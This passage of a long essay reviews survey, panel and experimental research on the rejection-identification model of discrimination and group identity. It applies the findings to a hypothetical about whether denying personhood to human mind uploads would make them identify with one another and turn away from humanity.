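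### The arithmetic of partial recovery

Branscombe and colleagues analysed the answers with a form of path analysis, in which the researcher draws a diagram with an arrow from each supposed cause to its supposed effects. A computer then finds the arrow weights that best reproduce the correlations in the data. Suppose the arrow from perceived prejudice to identification has a weight of .29. Two people who differ by one standard deviation in perceived prejudice, but are alike in any other causes in the diagram, should then differ on average by .29 standard deviations in identification.

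Their version, structural equation modelling, also allows for the imprecision of questionnaires. The scenarios and the questions about the past both measure perceived prejudice imperfectly, so the computer estimates what the two measures have in common and connects the arrows to that estimate.

In the diagram, perceived prejudice can affect well-being directly, or indirectly by way of identification. The size of the indirect effect is the product of the two weights along the way, so:

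total effect = direct effect + (path to identification × path from identification)

Major and colleagues quote the weights for the personal outcome. The direct effect is −.33, the path to identification is .29 and the path from identification is .36. That makes

−.33 + (.29 × .36) = −.33 + .10 = −.23

Branscombe and colleagues report a total of −.26. Rounding can't explain the difference. The path from identification would have to be about .24 to produce that total, so one of the published numbers is probably wrong. With either total, belonging restores between a fifth and a third of the loss, and people who see more prejudice still end up worse off.

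The total for collective well-being is −.16, a smaller net loss. Identification correlated at .47 with being glad to belong to one's groups and at .20 with personal self-esteem. Some of the .47 correlation is nearly built into the measures, since anyone who reports a strong attachment to an ethnic group will probably also report being glad to belong to groups.

The diagram reproduced the correlations well. The usual measure of mismatch, chi-square, was 17.67 with 14 degrees of freedom for the 130 people in this analysis. A model with no relationships at all scored 265.46 with 28. The comparative fit index (CFI) expresses how much of the second mismatch the researchers' model removes, after an allowance for the degrees of freedom:

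CFI = 1 − (17.67 − 14) / (265.46 − 28) = .985

Researchers generally regard a fit index above .90 as adequate. A good fit means only that the diagram is compatible with the correlations, and a model can fit them well while explaining little. This model accounted for 9 per cent of the differences in personal well-being and 19 per cent of those in collective well-being.

The harm from perceived prejudice is also less clear in simpler analyses. When Branscombe and colleagues ran ordinary regressions that held identification constant, perceived prejudice did not significantly predict any of the four measures of well-being, though all four results were in the expected direction. The harm was significant only in the full model. This may be because the full model corrects for poor measurement, as intended, but a finding that depends on that correction deserves less confidence than one that appears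 with or without it.

### What a single survey leaves open

Everyone answered all the questions at one sitting, so the survey provides correlations but no evidence of change over time. The model's causal arrows come from the theory. Branscombe and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and tested several alternative models, some of which fitted better than their own.

One rival was the discounting account, which predicts that seeing prejudice everywhere protects self-esteem. It fitted the data almost perfectly, with a CFI of 1.000. But the account requires positive weights, and the weights were −.15 and −.19, neither significant. That is a fair reason to reject it as a theory of pervasive prejudice.

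In a second rival model, low well-being leads people to perceive more prejudice. This model also had a CFI of 1.000, but Branscombe and colleagues rejected it because the path from well-being to perceived prejudice was not significant. However, the path's weight was −.24, not much smaller in magnitude than the .29 on which their own model relies. With 130 people, a real effect of that size can easily fail to reach significance.

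They also considered whether people who already identify strongly are quicker to see prejudice. When they allowed influence in both directions, the path from identification back to perceived prejudice was only .06 and not significant, while the path they had predicted remained significant. This is weak evidence, because two variables have only one correlation between them, and splitting it into an influence each way takes extra assumptions about the rest of the model. The two-way model also fitted worse than the original (20.66 against 17.67). Adding a path cannot make a model fit worse, so the two must have differed in some other way.

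The theory's main link is also less consistent than the combined model suggests. Identification had a correlation of .26 with reports of past discrimination but only .09 with the scenarios, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. Yet the ten scenarios are the better measure of pervasiveness, because they cover many parts of life and measure what a person expects to happen. People who felt that racism had already harmed them tended to identify more, while suspicion of estate agents and traffic police made little difference. If the same held for uploads, Joan's upload would identify with other uploads much more because she lost her own house than because she believed that biological humans are generally biased.

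Major and colleagues raise a different worry, that surveys like this one do not separate bad treatment from the belief that prejudice caused it. They cite a study of three samples of working women. The more unwanted sexual behaviour the women had experienced at work, the worse they felt, and it made no difference whether they called it harassment. Temperament could also confound the results. In a study of African Americans, those who were more anxious about racial rejection had lower self-esteem, but the link almost vanished (−.09) once the researchers controlled for anxiety about rejection by friends and partners.

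Branscombe and colleagues also cited a 1998 article by Ruggiero and Major as evidence that devalued groups play down prejudice while privileged groups are quick to claim it. Ruggiero later retracted the article, saying there were serious questions about the validity of the data. In a similar experiment by McCoy and Major, women who heard that half the judges were biased blamed a bad grade on discrimination more readily than men did. The 1999 survey does not depend on the retracted article, and the retraction slightly strengthens the case that uploads would recognise prejudice when they encountered it.

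### Hostility in the same data

Perceived prejudice correlated more strongly with hostility to Whites than with identification. The scenarios and the questions about the past each had a correlation of .43 with hostility. Participants who identified more strongly with other African Americans also tended to be more hostile (.35). These correlations are the study's most troubling results for anyone worried about premise 5, that a stronger upload identity would bring hostility or a weaker human identity.

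The hostility results are weaker than they sound. The questions covered thinking bad things about White people in the street and using words like "redneck", which are milder than wanting to hurt anyone. The direction of causation is also uncertain here, since someone who already dislikes White people will more readily suspect the waiter of prejudice, and none of the alternative models put hostility first. Hostility had no significant correlation with any measure of well-being, so it did not seem to help people. Joan's upload could presumably get comfort from the company of other uploads without hating her son.

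The survey did not test the other half of premise 5. Branscombe and colleagues did not ask participants how American they felt, so the survey gives no reason to think that those who drew closer to other African Americans had drawn away from the country.

### Women, men and foreign students

If the model depends on discrimination being pervasive, it should hold for women but not for men, who meet sexism less often and in milder forms. Schmitt, Branscombe and colleagues tested this on 220 female and 203 male undergraduates in *Perceiving Discrimination Against One’s Gender Group has Different Implications for Well-Being*. Women who perceived more discrimination identified more with women and had lower well-being (total effect −.15). Among men, perceived discrimination was not significantly linked to identification with men or to well-being.

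Schmitt and colleagues then tested a version for women in which identification led to perceived discrimination, and it fitted just as well. The weights were .17 for the path between identification and perceived discrimination, .20 from identification to well-being and −.18 from perceived discrimination to well-being. With these weights, the original model's formula gives −.18 + (.17 × .20) = −.15, the same total as before, because reversing the arrow between the two causes in a diagram where all three factors are connected leaves the fit and the weights unchanged. A survey like this one therefore cannot show which way that arrow points.

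Begeny and Huo (2016) use two studies to make a good case for the reverse direction. On their account, people who feel valued by their ethnic group come to see ethnicity as more central to who they are, interpret everyday encounters in terms of it, and so notice more discrimination. Both directions could be true at once, in which case a small difference in treatment might grow into a strong identity. Testing this requires following the same people over time, as Ramos, Cassidy and colleagues (2012) did in *A longitudinal investigation of the rejection-identification hypothesis*.

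Later tests of the model have had mixed results. *Consequences of Perceived Personal and Group Discrimination* lists support for it among women, older adults, and Black and Latino Americans, along with several studies that supported it only in part and a couple that did not support it at all. Some of this variation may come from what researchers ask. In *Perceived group and personal discrimination*, Bourguignon, Seron and colleagues (2006) surveyed African immigrants in Belgium and measured personal and group discrimination separately. Those who reported more discrimination against themselves had lower self-esteem, while those who saw more discrimination against Africans in general had higher self-esteem. Knowing that one's whole group has the same trouble may be some consolation. The 1999 survey could not have detected this because it asked people mainly about what had happened or would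 happen to them personally.

African Americans and women were already groups before psychologists surveyed them. African Americans who are rejected can turn to churches, music, political organisations and several centuries of shared history. The first uploads would have none of these. *Constructing a minority group identity out of shared rejection* (Schmitt, Spears and Branscombe, 2003) reports a study of a group much more like them, international students at a university. A student from Brazil and a student from Korea may have no language, religion or past in common, but the people around them treat both as foreigners.

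The students who perceived more prejudice at the host university identified more with other international students, a category the hosts had imposed, and this partly offset the harm to their self-esteem. They did not identify any more with their home countries. By analogy, an upload who felt rejected might turn to other uploads, whatever their backgrounds, sooner than to the retired teachers or lapsed Methodists she used to feel at home with.

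Of the cross-sectional tests, this one gives the hypothesis the strongest support, because it suggests that premise 4 does not require a shared history. It has the same weakness as the others, since students who spent their time with other foreigners might have heard more stories of prejudice. The students also probably had some experiences in common, such as visa problems and orientation weeks, and they could meet one another, which fifty uploads on rival companies' servers might not be able to do.

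## Studies that follow the same people over time

Joan's upload might turn to other uploads because biological humans had rejected her, or she might notice the rejection because she already thought of herself as an upload. A single survey cannot show which happened. A panel study, which asks the same people the same questions two or more times, has a better chance. Psychologists have run well over a dozen panels on discrimination and identity since 1999, mostly with teenagers and students from ethnic minorities. Some fit the rejection-identification model, while others suggest that identity comes first. In several, people who experienced discrimination later felt worse about their own group, the opposite of what the model predicts.

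### How a panel tells before from after

Suppose researchers survey a few hundred uploads in January and again a year later. Each time they ask how much discrimination the uploads have met and how strongly they identify with other uploads. In a cross-lagged panel model, a computer fits two equations to the answers, each with some error left over:

identification in year 2 = a × identification in year 1 + b × discrimination in year 1

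discrimination in year 2 = c × discrimination in year 1 + d × identification in year 1

The numbers a and c measure how closely people keep their rank relative to one another from one year to the next. If b is positive and d is near zero, uploads who reported more discrimination in the first year ended up more attached to other uploads than those who started out equally attached but reported less discrimination. Early attachment did not predict later reports of discrimination. The rejection-identification model requires this order, in which discrimination comes before attachment. Psychologists call the reverse order, in which identity makes people quicker to see discrimination, the identification-attribution model. Both b and d can be positive, in which case perceived discrimination and attachment each increase the other.

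The method has a trap, which is that it can find an effect when nobody has changed. Suppose some uploads live in hostile towns and also identify strongly, for reasons that go back long before the study, while others do neither. Everyone answers with a little random error. Say that people's answers to each question correlate at .7 with their answers a year later, and that discrimination and identification correlate at .35, whether the researchers compare answers from the same year or from different years. Then

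b = (.35 − .7 × .35) / (1 − .35²) = .12

The model would estimate that discrimination raises identification even though no upload's actual attachment had changed. This happens because one year's answer measures someone's general attachment imperfectly, and knowing that she lives in a hostile town improves the prediction. An effect of .12 is about as large as most effects in this literature.

Ellen Hamaker and colleagues proposed the usual remedy in 2015. Their model splits each answer into the person's average over the whole study and that year's deviation from it, and estimates effects only between the deviations. Researchers can therefore test whether Joan's upload becomes more attached to other uploads than usual after a year with more refusals than usual, which is much closer to what the hypothesis claims.

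Switching to a within-person analysis can change the result. In *Inter-Relations Between Ethnic-Racial Discrimination and Ethnic-Racial Identity Among Early Adolescents*, Del Toro, Hughes and Way (2021) followed 139 Asian American and 102 Latinx adolescents for three years. Among the Asian American students, discrimination and commitment to their ethnic group reinforced each other, but this appeared only in the within-person analysis.

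The remedy also has a drawback, because a person's average absorbs any effect that discrimination had on her before the study began or had evenly throughout it. If ten years of refusals have made an upload a devoted member of her association, her devotion counts as a fixed trait in the model. Within-person models are good at detecting the effect of an unusually bad year but poor at detecting the effect of a bad decade, which is what Premise 1 is about.

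### Panels in which discrimination came first

The clearest support for the rejection-identification model comes from Ramos and colleagues, who followed 113 international students for two years. Students who perceived more discrimination came to identify more with their minority group, and identification did not lead to perceived discrimination. Of the three parts of identification they measured, discrimination specifically affected the cognitive part, which is roughly how far someone thinks of herself as a member, rather than how she feels about being one. The sample was small, though international students are one of the closer parallels to uploads.

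Cronin, Levin and colleagues (2012), in *Ethnic identification in response to perceived discrimination protects well-being and promotes activism*, also found the predicted order among Latino students at an American university. Students who perceived more discrimination later identified more with their ethnic group. Stronger identification went with better well-being and more ethnic activism, which need not involve hostility to anyone. Stronge, Barlow and Sengupta (2015), in *Perceived Discrimination Predicts Increased Support for Political Rights and Life Satisfaction*, similarly report that ethnic identity links discrimination to life satisfaction and support for political rights.

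The three-year study of Asian and Latinx adolescents also partly fits. Among the Latinx students, heightened discrimination preceded a rise in centrality, which is how important people consider their ethnicity to be to who they are. But Latinx students who felt better about their group later reported less discrimination, which neither the rejection-identification model nor its rival predicts.

### Panels in which it did not, or did harm

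Gonzales-Backen, Meca and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the temporal order of ethnic identity and perceived discrimination*, tested the two models against each other with 302 Hispanic immigrant adolescents in Miami and Los Angeles, who were about fourteen and a half at the start. Those who had explored their ethnic identity more, by asking and learning about their background, perceived more discrimination a year later, while those with a stronger sense of belonging perceived less. Perceived discrimination did not predict later exploration.

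A teenager who reads about the history of her people may come to recognise insults she used to miss. It is harder to say why belonging would have the opposite effect. Perhaps someone who feels she belongs takes fewer ambiguous remarks as insults, or spends more time with people who don't make such remarks.

Other panel studies suggest that discrimination damages people's feelings about their own group. Hou, Kim and colleagues (2015), in *Longitudinal Reciprocal Relationships Between Discrimination and Ethnic Affect or Depressive Symptoms*, surveyed 444 Chinese American adolescents three times at four-year intervals, starting at about age thirteen. Discrimination in early adolescence predicted weaker positive feelings about being Chinese four years later, and weaker positive feelings in early adolescence predicted more discrimination later. Between middle adolescence and early adulthood, the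 links were in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

Del Toro and colleagues followed 387 Black, Dominican American and Chinese American children through three grades of middle school, from the age of 11 or 12. They asked separately about discrimination from other children and from adults outside school. Children who reported one standard deviation more discrimination from other children felt 0.13 standard deviations less committed to their ethnic group a year later, and regarded it 0.12 standard deviations less positively. Discrimination from adults had no such effect. Commitment and regard did not predict later discrimination. Unlike most earlier researchers, Del Toro and colleagues tested directly whether the effects in the two directions differed. Discrimination from either source led to slightly more exploration of ethnic identity (0.05), and exploration led to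 slightly more perceived discrimination (0.03).

They attribute this to how seriously children of this age take their peers' opinions. They add that closeness might matter more than age, because the adults in their survey were mostly strangers and they had no usable data on teachers. If so, a refusal from Joan's son could do more to make her dislike being an upload than one from the registrar.

These results persist in within-person analysis. *Within-Person Fluctuations in Ethnic–Racial Affect and Discrimination-Based Stress* describes a study that tracked Mexican-origin adolescents every year for six years. When an adolescent's experience of discrimination rose, they were less clear a year later about what their ethnicity meant to them and felt less positive about it.

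The most recent panel study had similar results. Karataş, Vietze and colleagues (2026), in *The costs of peer ethnic discrimination*, surveyed 280 high-school students from ethnic minorities in north-eastern Italy three times over 13 weeks. Students who had experienced more discrimination from peers had more negative feelings about their own ethnic group later (.14), and those with more negative feelings reported more discrimination later (.12 to .13). The study used the older kind of model, so stable differences between students could account for part of both effects. The students also reported few negative feelings at any point, averaging about 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 4, so the effect was mild discomfort with their background rather than rejection of it.

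### What might explain the split

The best explanation is that researchers mean different things by identification. Discrimination tended to raise scores on questions about how much people thought about their group or how large a part of themselves it was, and to lower scores on questions about how they felt about belonging. Commitment, which combines the two, rose among the Asian American adolescents and fell among Del Toro's children.

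That would be a problem for the rejection-identification model, in which comfort comes from enjoying being a member of the group. An upload whose bank and church keep reminding her that she is one might think about it every day and wish she were something else. She would be a poor recruit for a movement, and might instead try to get herself recognised as Joan.

This explanation fits the better-documented panels, but the older literature is too muddled to confirm it. Del Toro and colleagues cite a study of Latino ninth and tenth graders as finding that discrimination went with lower regard for one's group, at least for boys, but Karataş and colleagues cite the same study as support for the rejection-identification model, also for boys.

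Age may also explain why the results differ. Much of the support for the model comes from university students, and much of the evidence against it comes from children between 11 and 15. Del Toro and colleagues suggest that younger adolescents are less able to keep a good opinion of their group when others attack it, and they cite the fact that the effect disappeared as Hou's participants grew up. But Hou and colleagues report that the strength of the links did not change significantly between periods, so the effect may have been the same at 17, when it was significant, and at 21, when it was not, with a little more noise. And in a panel of African Americans that Del Toro and colleagues cite, the drop in regard appeared among older adolescents but not younger ones. Panels of elderly people would be useful, since the first uploads would probably be copies of them, but most of this research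 took place in schools.

The results might also depend on how new the group is and which group the researchers asked about. Karataş's students came from 53 countries of origin, and each answered questions about their own heritage culture. They were not asked how attached they felt to the other children whom Italians call foreigners. In the survey of international students in the previous section, those who perceived prejudice drew closer to other international students but no closer to their home countries. Some of the panels that found no rise in identification may therefore have measured identification with the wrong group. Researchers would make the same mistake with uploads if they asked Joan's upload whether discrimination had made her more attached to Methodism, instead of whether it had made her more attached to other uploads.

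How strongly people identify with a group at the start may also determine whether that identification grows or weakens. Ethier and Deaux, in *Negotiating Social Identity When Contexts Change*, followed Hispanic students through their first year at mainly Anglo universities. Students who arrived with a strong ethnic identity joined Hispanic activities on campus and came to identify more strongly, while those who arrived with a weak one felt more threatened and identified less as the year went on. The strong identifiers kept their identity by attaching it to something at college in place of the family and neighbourhood they had left. Uploads would all start with no upload identity, and the first ones might find nothing to attach one to.

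The length of the interval explains little across studies, because discrimination preceded worse feelings over both 13 weeks in Italy and four years among Chinese Americans. It can still matter within a single panel. Del Toro and colleagues found that the effects on commitment and regard had disappeared after two years, but the effect on exploration remained.

A more serious problem is that most of these young people met little discrimination. The groups in Del Toro's panel averaged between 0.2 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (all the time). The rejection-identification model concerns pervasive discrimination, so panels of children who are sometimes teased are weak evidence about what happens to people whom every court and bank turns away. They are reasonable evidence that low levels of rejection do not reliably build a group identity, which is relevant to uploads if only a few states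 denied them personhood.

### Losing the larger group

Changes in people's attachment to the larger group matter more for premise 5. Joan's upload belongs to humanity, or thinks she does, just as an immigrant's daughter in Cologne may think she belongs to Germany. In 2009 Inga Jasinskaja-Lahti and two colleagues proposed the rejection-disidentification model, in which people who face discrimination identify less with the larger group they share with the majority, and then come to think worse of the majority. An eight-year follow-up of Russian and Estonian immigrants in Finland supported the model.

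Jasinskaja-Lahti, Mähönen and Ketokivi (2012), in *The dynamics of ethnic discrimination, identities, and outgroup attitudes*, then tested the idea on Ingrian Finns, whose situation is unusually close to an upload's. They are descendants of Finns who moved to Russia between the seventeenth and early twentieth centuries. When the Soviet Union opened up, they gained the right to apply to return to Finland as Finns. Most speak Russian, and many Finns regard them as Russians. Ingrian Finns have had to persuade people who share their ancestry that they belong to the same nation, much as Joan's upload would have to persuade her son that she is still one of the family.

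The researchers surveyed 224 prospective migrants in Russia in 2008, then surveyed 158 of them again within about 15 months of their arrival in Finland, and 127 of those a year or more later. They asked people how much discrimination they expected before the move and how much they had met afterwards. Those who had met more than they expected tended to identify less as Finns (a correlation of −.57 between the changes) and to think worse of Finns (−.56). Their Russian identity showed no link with discrimination in any of the three surveys, although it was only moderate at the start and could have risen considerably.

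These correlations are large, but neither discrimination nor identity in one wave predicted the other in the next, so the study cannot show which changed first. The researchers also changed the question, from identification with Ingrian Finns in Russia to the feeling of belonging to Finnish society in Finland. Some of the "weakening" may therefore reflect the difference between identifying with an ethnic group and feeling part of a country where, at the first follow-up, 47 per cent of the sample was unemployed.

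*Identity threat and identity multiplicity among minority youth* (Fleischmann, Leszczensky and Pink, 2019) provides better evidence about which came first. Over a thousand pupils from immigrant families in nine German schools answered its survey three times, at nine-month intervals, starting at about age thirteen. Each time, they rated their attachment to Germany, to their family's country of origin and to their religion with the same four questions, such as whether the country or religion was dear to them.

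Pupils who reported more discrimination identified less with Germany nine months later, but weak identification with Germany did not predict later discrimination. Stable differences between pupils would be unlikely to produce this result on their own, because they tend to create the larger false effect on whichever measure is less steady over time. Discrimination was the less steady measure here, but the effect found was on identification.

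The effect was small. One extra point of discrimination, on a scale from 1 to 4, was associated with a drop of 0.071 points in German identification, on a scale from 1 to 5. About 66 per cent of a difference in pupils' German identification persisted from one wave to the next, so if the extra discrimination continued for years at the same rates, the loss would level off at .071 / (1 − .658), or about a fifth of a point. A survey of a thousand people could detect a loss of that size, but it would be hard to notice in any one person.

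"Disidentification" is also too strong a word for what these researchers measured. If a pupil used to agree that Germany was dear to her and now neither agrees nor disagrees, she identifies with Germany more weakly but has not actively distanced herself from it.

### Do the two identities trade off?

Premise 5 holds only if a stronger upload identity comes with a weaker human one, or with hostility. Such a trade-off is not general, since the German pupils who felt more Turkish or more Muslim did not tend to feel less German. German identification correlated positively with both ethnic identification (.14, .10 and .17) and religious identification (.13, .23 and .08) in every wave, though not all of these correlations were significant. Most pupils felt strongly attached to their family's country and moderately attached to Germany.

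The pattern varies from place to place. Fleischmann and colleagues cite earlier work on Muslim minorities in five European cities, which found that minority and national identities went together in Brussels, conflicted in Amsterdam, and had no significant relationship in Rotterdam or Antwerp. They also cite similar findings elsewhere. In *Changes in Turkish- and resettler-origin adolescents' acculturation profiles of identification*, Jugert, Pink and colleagues (2020) call people "integrated" if they identify strongly with both their ethnic and national groups, and "separated" if they identify strongly with only the ethnic group. An integrated upload would identify strongly both as an upload and as a human being. The hypothesis predicts that denying her personhood would make her separated, so that she identified strongly as an upload but only weakly as a human being.

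Fleischmann and colleagues conclude that discrimination does produce more conflict between identities, but their own figures give this only faint support. Discrimination had no significant direct effect on ethnic or religious identification. What they found was a roundabout route, in which discrimination weakened German identification and weaker German identification then predicted stronger religious identification. Multiplying the two steps gives

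−.071 × −.063 = .0045

So a pupil who reported one point more discrimination would score less than 0.005 points higher on religious identification eighteen months later. This effect was only marginally significant (p = .07), and it was not significant among the Muslim pupils, perhaps because their religious identification was already near the top of the scale.

In some cases the two did move together. Jasinskaja-Lahti and colleagues cite a longitudinal study of Jewish migrants from Russia to Israel, in which discrimination left people feeling alienated from Israel and closer to other Russians there. The migrants had come as Jews to live among Jews, so they too were rejected by people they thought of as their own. Uploads could react the same way. But the migrants had a large Russian-speaking community in Israel to join, and the Ingrian Finns, who had a similar claim to belong and also had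 a Russian-speaking community nearby, did not come to see themselves as more Russian.

Weak attachment to the larger group may come before strong attachment to the smaller one rather than result from it. Karataş and colleagues mention a study of college students in which discrimination strengthened ethnic commitment among those with a low national orientation. If the same held for uploads, denying them personhood would strengthen a separate identity among those who had already stopped feeling human.

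On the whole, the two identities change separately. Discrimination weakened attachment to the larger group in Germany, and probably in Finland, without reliably strengthening attachment to the smaller one. This counts against premise 5 as a claim about how a strong upload identity affects a human one. It does not make the feared outcome much less likely, because denying uploads personhood might weaken their human identity directly. That wouldn't require premise 4, since people can stop feeling part of one group without having another to join. Fifty uploads on rival companies' servers who had never spoken to each other could each stop caring about humanity.

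### Distrust, and the people who move closer

Weaker belonging seems to bring some hostility, though less action than one might fear. A survey of 955 Russian-speakers in Estonia, Finland and Norway tested the rejection-disidentification model with distrust of the majority added. Participants were surveyed only once, so the study cannot show which changes came first. People who perceived more discrimination identified much less with the country (a correlation of −.42) and only trivially more as Russians (.07). For each additional point of perceived discrimination, they rated the majority about 8 points colder on a 0-to-100 thermometer. Distrust accounted for about 3.5 of those points and weaker national identification for about 2.5. Among people with equal levels of perceived discrimination, trust and national identification, those who felt more Russian were slightly warmer towards the majority.

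The survey also asked whether people would defend the rights of Russian-speakers in a public debate, or speak up when they saw discrimination. Perceived discrimination made them more willing to do so (.23), but it also made them trust the majority less and feel less part of the country, which made them less willing (−.19), so the two effects nearly cancelled out. People who distrust the majority and feel less part of the country may see little point in speaking up. By analogy, uploads who had stopped trusting biological humans might send fewer petitions, and a legislature could easily mistake this for contentment.

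Some people respond to discrimination by moving towards the group that discriminates. In *When experiencing discrimination predicts greater outgroup affiliation*, Ibasco, Ahmed and colleagues connect this response to intergroup mobility, which is much the same as permeability. An upload who still hoped to get her name and house back might dress her avatar conservatively, avoid other uploads and praise the registrar's work.

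## Experiments that manipulate rejection

A panel study can show that discrimination came before a change in identity, but a third factor may have caused both. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing which participants hear that other people reject their group. Those who hear this and those who don't should otherwise be alike on average, so any difference in how strongly they identify with the group afterwards comes from the message or from chance.

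Experiments on rejection have limited realism because psychologists cannot take away people's citizenship. Instead, researchers can show people a newspaper article, quote an opinion poll or have an assistant say something hurtful, and then hand out a questionnaire. These experiments provide good evidence that rejection hurts people and makes them angry. The evidence that it changes which group they feel they belong to is weaker, and most of it shows the effect only under certain conditions.

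### A group that people join on purpose

Most tests of the rejection-identification model concern groups that people are born into. *Rebels with a Cause* (Jetten, Branscombe and colleagues, 2001) studied people with body piercings, who joined their group by choice and share no ancestry or homeland. In the first of two studies, people who perceived more discrimination identified more with others who had piercings, and those who identified more tried harder to set their group apart from the mainstream. In the second, the researchers manipulated how much discrimination participants perceived against people with piercings. Participants who perceived more discrimination identified more strongly with the group, and those who identified more strongly also thought more highly of the group.

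The second study supports the model's central causal claim directly, which neither the 1999 survey nor any panel study could do. Like the survey of international students, it also supports premise 4, since people with piercings have very little shared history. The link between identifying with the group and wanting to differ from the mainstream is less secure, because it comes from the first study, which only measured correlations. People who already want to differ from the mainstream may seek out others with piercings for that reason.

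The result is also slightly odd because, according to the theory, people who can leave a low-status group have less reason to commit to it, and a person can take out a nose ring. Perhaps these people did not want to leave because they liked looking different, and so partly welcomed disapproval from the mainstream. That explanation would not apply to Joan, who had herself scanned because she was dying and did not want to annoy anyone.

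### Who does the rejecting

Nera, Jetten and colleagues (2022), in *‘Who wants to silence us’?*, tested the model on people whom others call conspiracy theorists. Other people had already given this label to the participants in the first two studies (97 and 364 people). In the third (747 people), the researchers applied it themselves at the start.

In all three studies, participants who perceived more discrimination against conspiracy theorists identified more with them and were more likely to believe that the discrimination was itself a conspiracy. But when the researchers used made-up opinion polls to manipulate how much discrimination the public seemed to favour, identification did not change. They pooled the results in a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, and found moderate support for no effect. In the third study they also manipulated discrimination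 by people in power, and this did raise identification.

So the same people can show a reliable correlation between perceived discrimination and identification, yet not respond when an experimenter changes how much discrimination they expect from the public. That should lower confidence in the surveys. Something other than public hostility must have produced at least part of the correlation, possibly because people who think of themselves as conspiracy theorists look out for signs of persecution.

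The difference between the public and the powerful makes sense, because a stranger's bad opinion is easier to ignore than a decision by someone who can close your account. If it holds generally, a law against uploads would unite them more than an unfriendly poll would. The difference may not generalize, because the effect of powerholders comes from a single study, and conspiracy theorists already suspect the powerful, so news of official discrimination confirms what they believe. A retired teacher who has always trusted the courts might be bewildered instead.

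Rejection by people without power also matters. In the middle-school panel described in the previous section, rejection by other children made pupils less committed to their ethnic group, while rejection by adults, mostly strangers, did not. Perhaps rejection by officials drives people together, while rejection by friends makes them ashamed. That would fit both results, but one comes from American twelve-year-olds and the other from adult conspiracy theorists, and no experiment has compared rejection by officials with rejection by friends.

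### Who wants distance, and who can leave

The wish to differ, which may explain the piercing results, also matters in other groups. Ramos, Jetten and colleagues (2013), in *Minority goals for interaction with the majority*, proposed that rejection strengthens identification only in people who want to keep some distance from the majority. They first found this pattern in surveys of Chinese immigrants in Australia and of rural migrant workers' children in a Chinese city. They then manipulated perceived discrimination among Romanian immigrants in France and Polish immigrants in Scotland. In a fourth study, of international students in Australia, they manipulated both perceived discrimination and the students' goals.

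The results agreed across the four studies. Among people who sought distance from the majority, those facing high discrimination identified more with their minority than those facing low discrimination. Among the rest, discrimination did not raise identification.

The fourth study matters most because it assigned the goal at random. Immigrants who keep their distance probably differ from other immigrants in many ways, such as having fewer local friends, and any of these differences might explain why they react differently to rejection. Random assignment removes that problem. The study also shows that the goal can change within a single session, at least a little.

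This puts a serious condition on the hypothesis. Joan's upload wants her husband, her house and her place on the electoral roll, which is nearly the opposite of seeking distance. If Ramos and colleagues are right, the first refusals should do little to attach her to other uploads. They would have more effect on an upload who already found biological humans slow and tiresome. But goals change with experience, and someone the registrar has turned away for ten years may stop wanting anything from him. The danger would then come in two stages. Refusal would first wear out the wish to belong, and only afterwards build a separate identity. The experiments test only whether the second stage follows once the first has happened.

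People may also differ in whether they can leave their group. Bourguignon, Yzerbyt and colleagues (2015), in *When does it hurt?*, manipulated permeability among 267 unemployed people, nearly all living on benefits, who were attending training activities in Belgium. Every participant saw the same photograph of earlier trainees, with 60 per cent of the faces circled. Depending on the caption, participants read that the circled people had since found jobs, that they had failed to, or only that they had kept in touch.

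The captions did not change average self-esteem, but they did change how self-esteem related to perceived discrimination. Among people shown the neutral caption, self-esteem was 0.29 points higher for each extra point, on a seven-point scale, of perceived discrimination against the unemployed as a group. This matches the same research group's earlier finding among African immigrants. The link disappeared with the hopeful caption and reversed with the discouraging one, where each extra point of perceived group discrimination went with self-esteem 0.32 points lower.

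Knowing that everyone in the same position has the same trouble may therefore comfort people only while they don't think much about whether they can leave that position. The comfort might not last for an upload that can't return to a body. The researchers randomised the captions but not the discrimination, so the slopes are still correlations.

Bourguignon and colleagues also asked how much participants identified with the unemployed, and the captions had no effect. This is the result that bears on premise 3, but it is weak evidence. Answers to the eleven questions, one of which asked whether people were pleased to be unemployed, were so weakly related (a reliability of .53) that almost half the variation in scores was noise. The discouraging caption was also fairly mild, since it implied that 40 per cent of the trainees had found work. The researchers still expect people to identify more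 with the unemployed when they see no way out of unemployment, and a better questionnaire might show this.

### Being told one does not belong

In the experiments described so far, nobody doubted which group the participants belonged to. Refusing to recognise an upload as the person who was scanned would be a different kind of rejection, and the closest experiments are on identity denial. *Where Are You Really From?* (Cheryan and Monin, 2005) studied identity denial among Asian American students at Stanford.

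They first established that the denial happens. White students rated photographs of faces, each labeled with a birthplace, on how American they looked. Asian faces with an American birthplace scored 4.20 out of 7, compared with 5.76 for White ones. Asian American students made nearly the same distinction. Yet in another survey, Asian Americans felt they belonged in America about as much as White students did (2.47 against 2.88 on a scale from −4 to 4). But they thought other Americans saw them as belonging less, with an average estimate of 1.41, compared with 2.96 among White students. About a third of the Asian Americans said strangers often took them for foreigners or non-native speakers of English.

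In the first experiment, a White assistant approached people on campus and asked some of them, "Do you speak English?" Everyone then listed as many American television shows from the 1980s as they could remember, while the assistant secretly timed them. Asian Americans who had heard the question spent an average of 3.11 minutes on the list, compared with 1.34 minutes for those who had not heard it. White participants did not spend any longer after hearing the question. The researchers interpreted the extra effort as identity assertion, an attempt to prove that one belongs.

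The two groups of Asian Americans differed by about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large, and the experiment included only twenty Asian Americans. Small samples often produce exaggerated effects, because only a large difference can reach significance. The number of shows people listed rose less convincingly, from 7.25 to 10.55.

The second experiment tested whether people who are denied a shared identity insist on it or leave it. Forty-three American-born Asian students first completed questionnaires about their American and Asian identities. At least a week later they came to a laboratory, where a White experimenter told some of them, "Actually, you have to be an American to be in this study." All the students who were told this replied that they were American. Then they completed the questionnaires again.

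Students whose Americanness the experimenter had questioned reported taking more part in American life than the other students did, for example through American friends, sports and music. The difference was about half a standard deviation after adjusting for their earlier answers. Their pride in America did not change. They were more offended than the other students, somewhat angrier, and liked the experimenter less. Even so, their anger was mild, averaging −2.00 on a scale from −4 (not at all) to 4 (very much).

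The students' Asian pride and claimed Asian practices did not change significantly. Cheryan and Monin conclude that the students did not distance themselves from their Asian identity, but the sample is too small to support this. Based on the published figures, the true effect on Asian pride could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.7 standard deviations to a rise of 0.1, so a large rise is unlikely. The students may have given up some Asian pride to look more American, which would be the opposite of what the rejection-identification model predicts.

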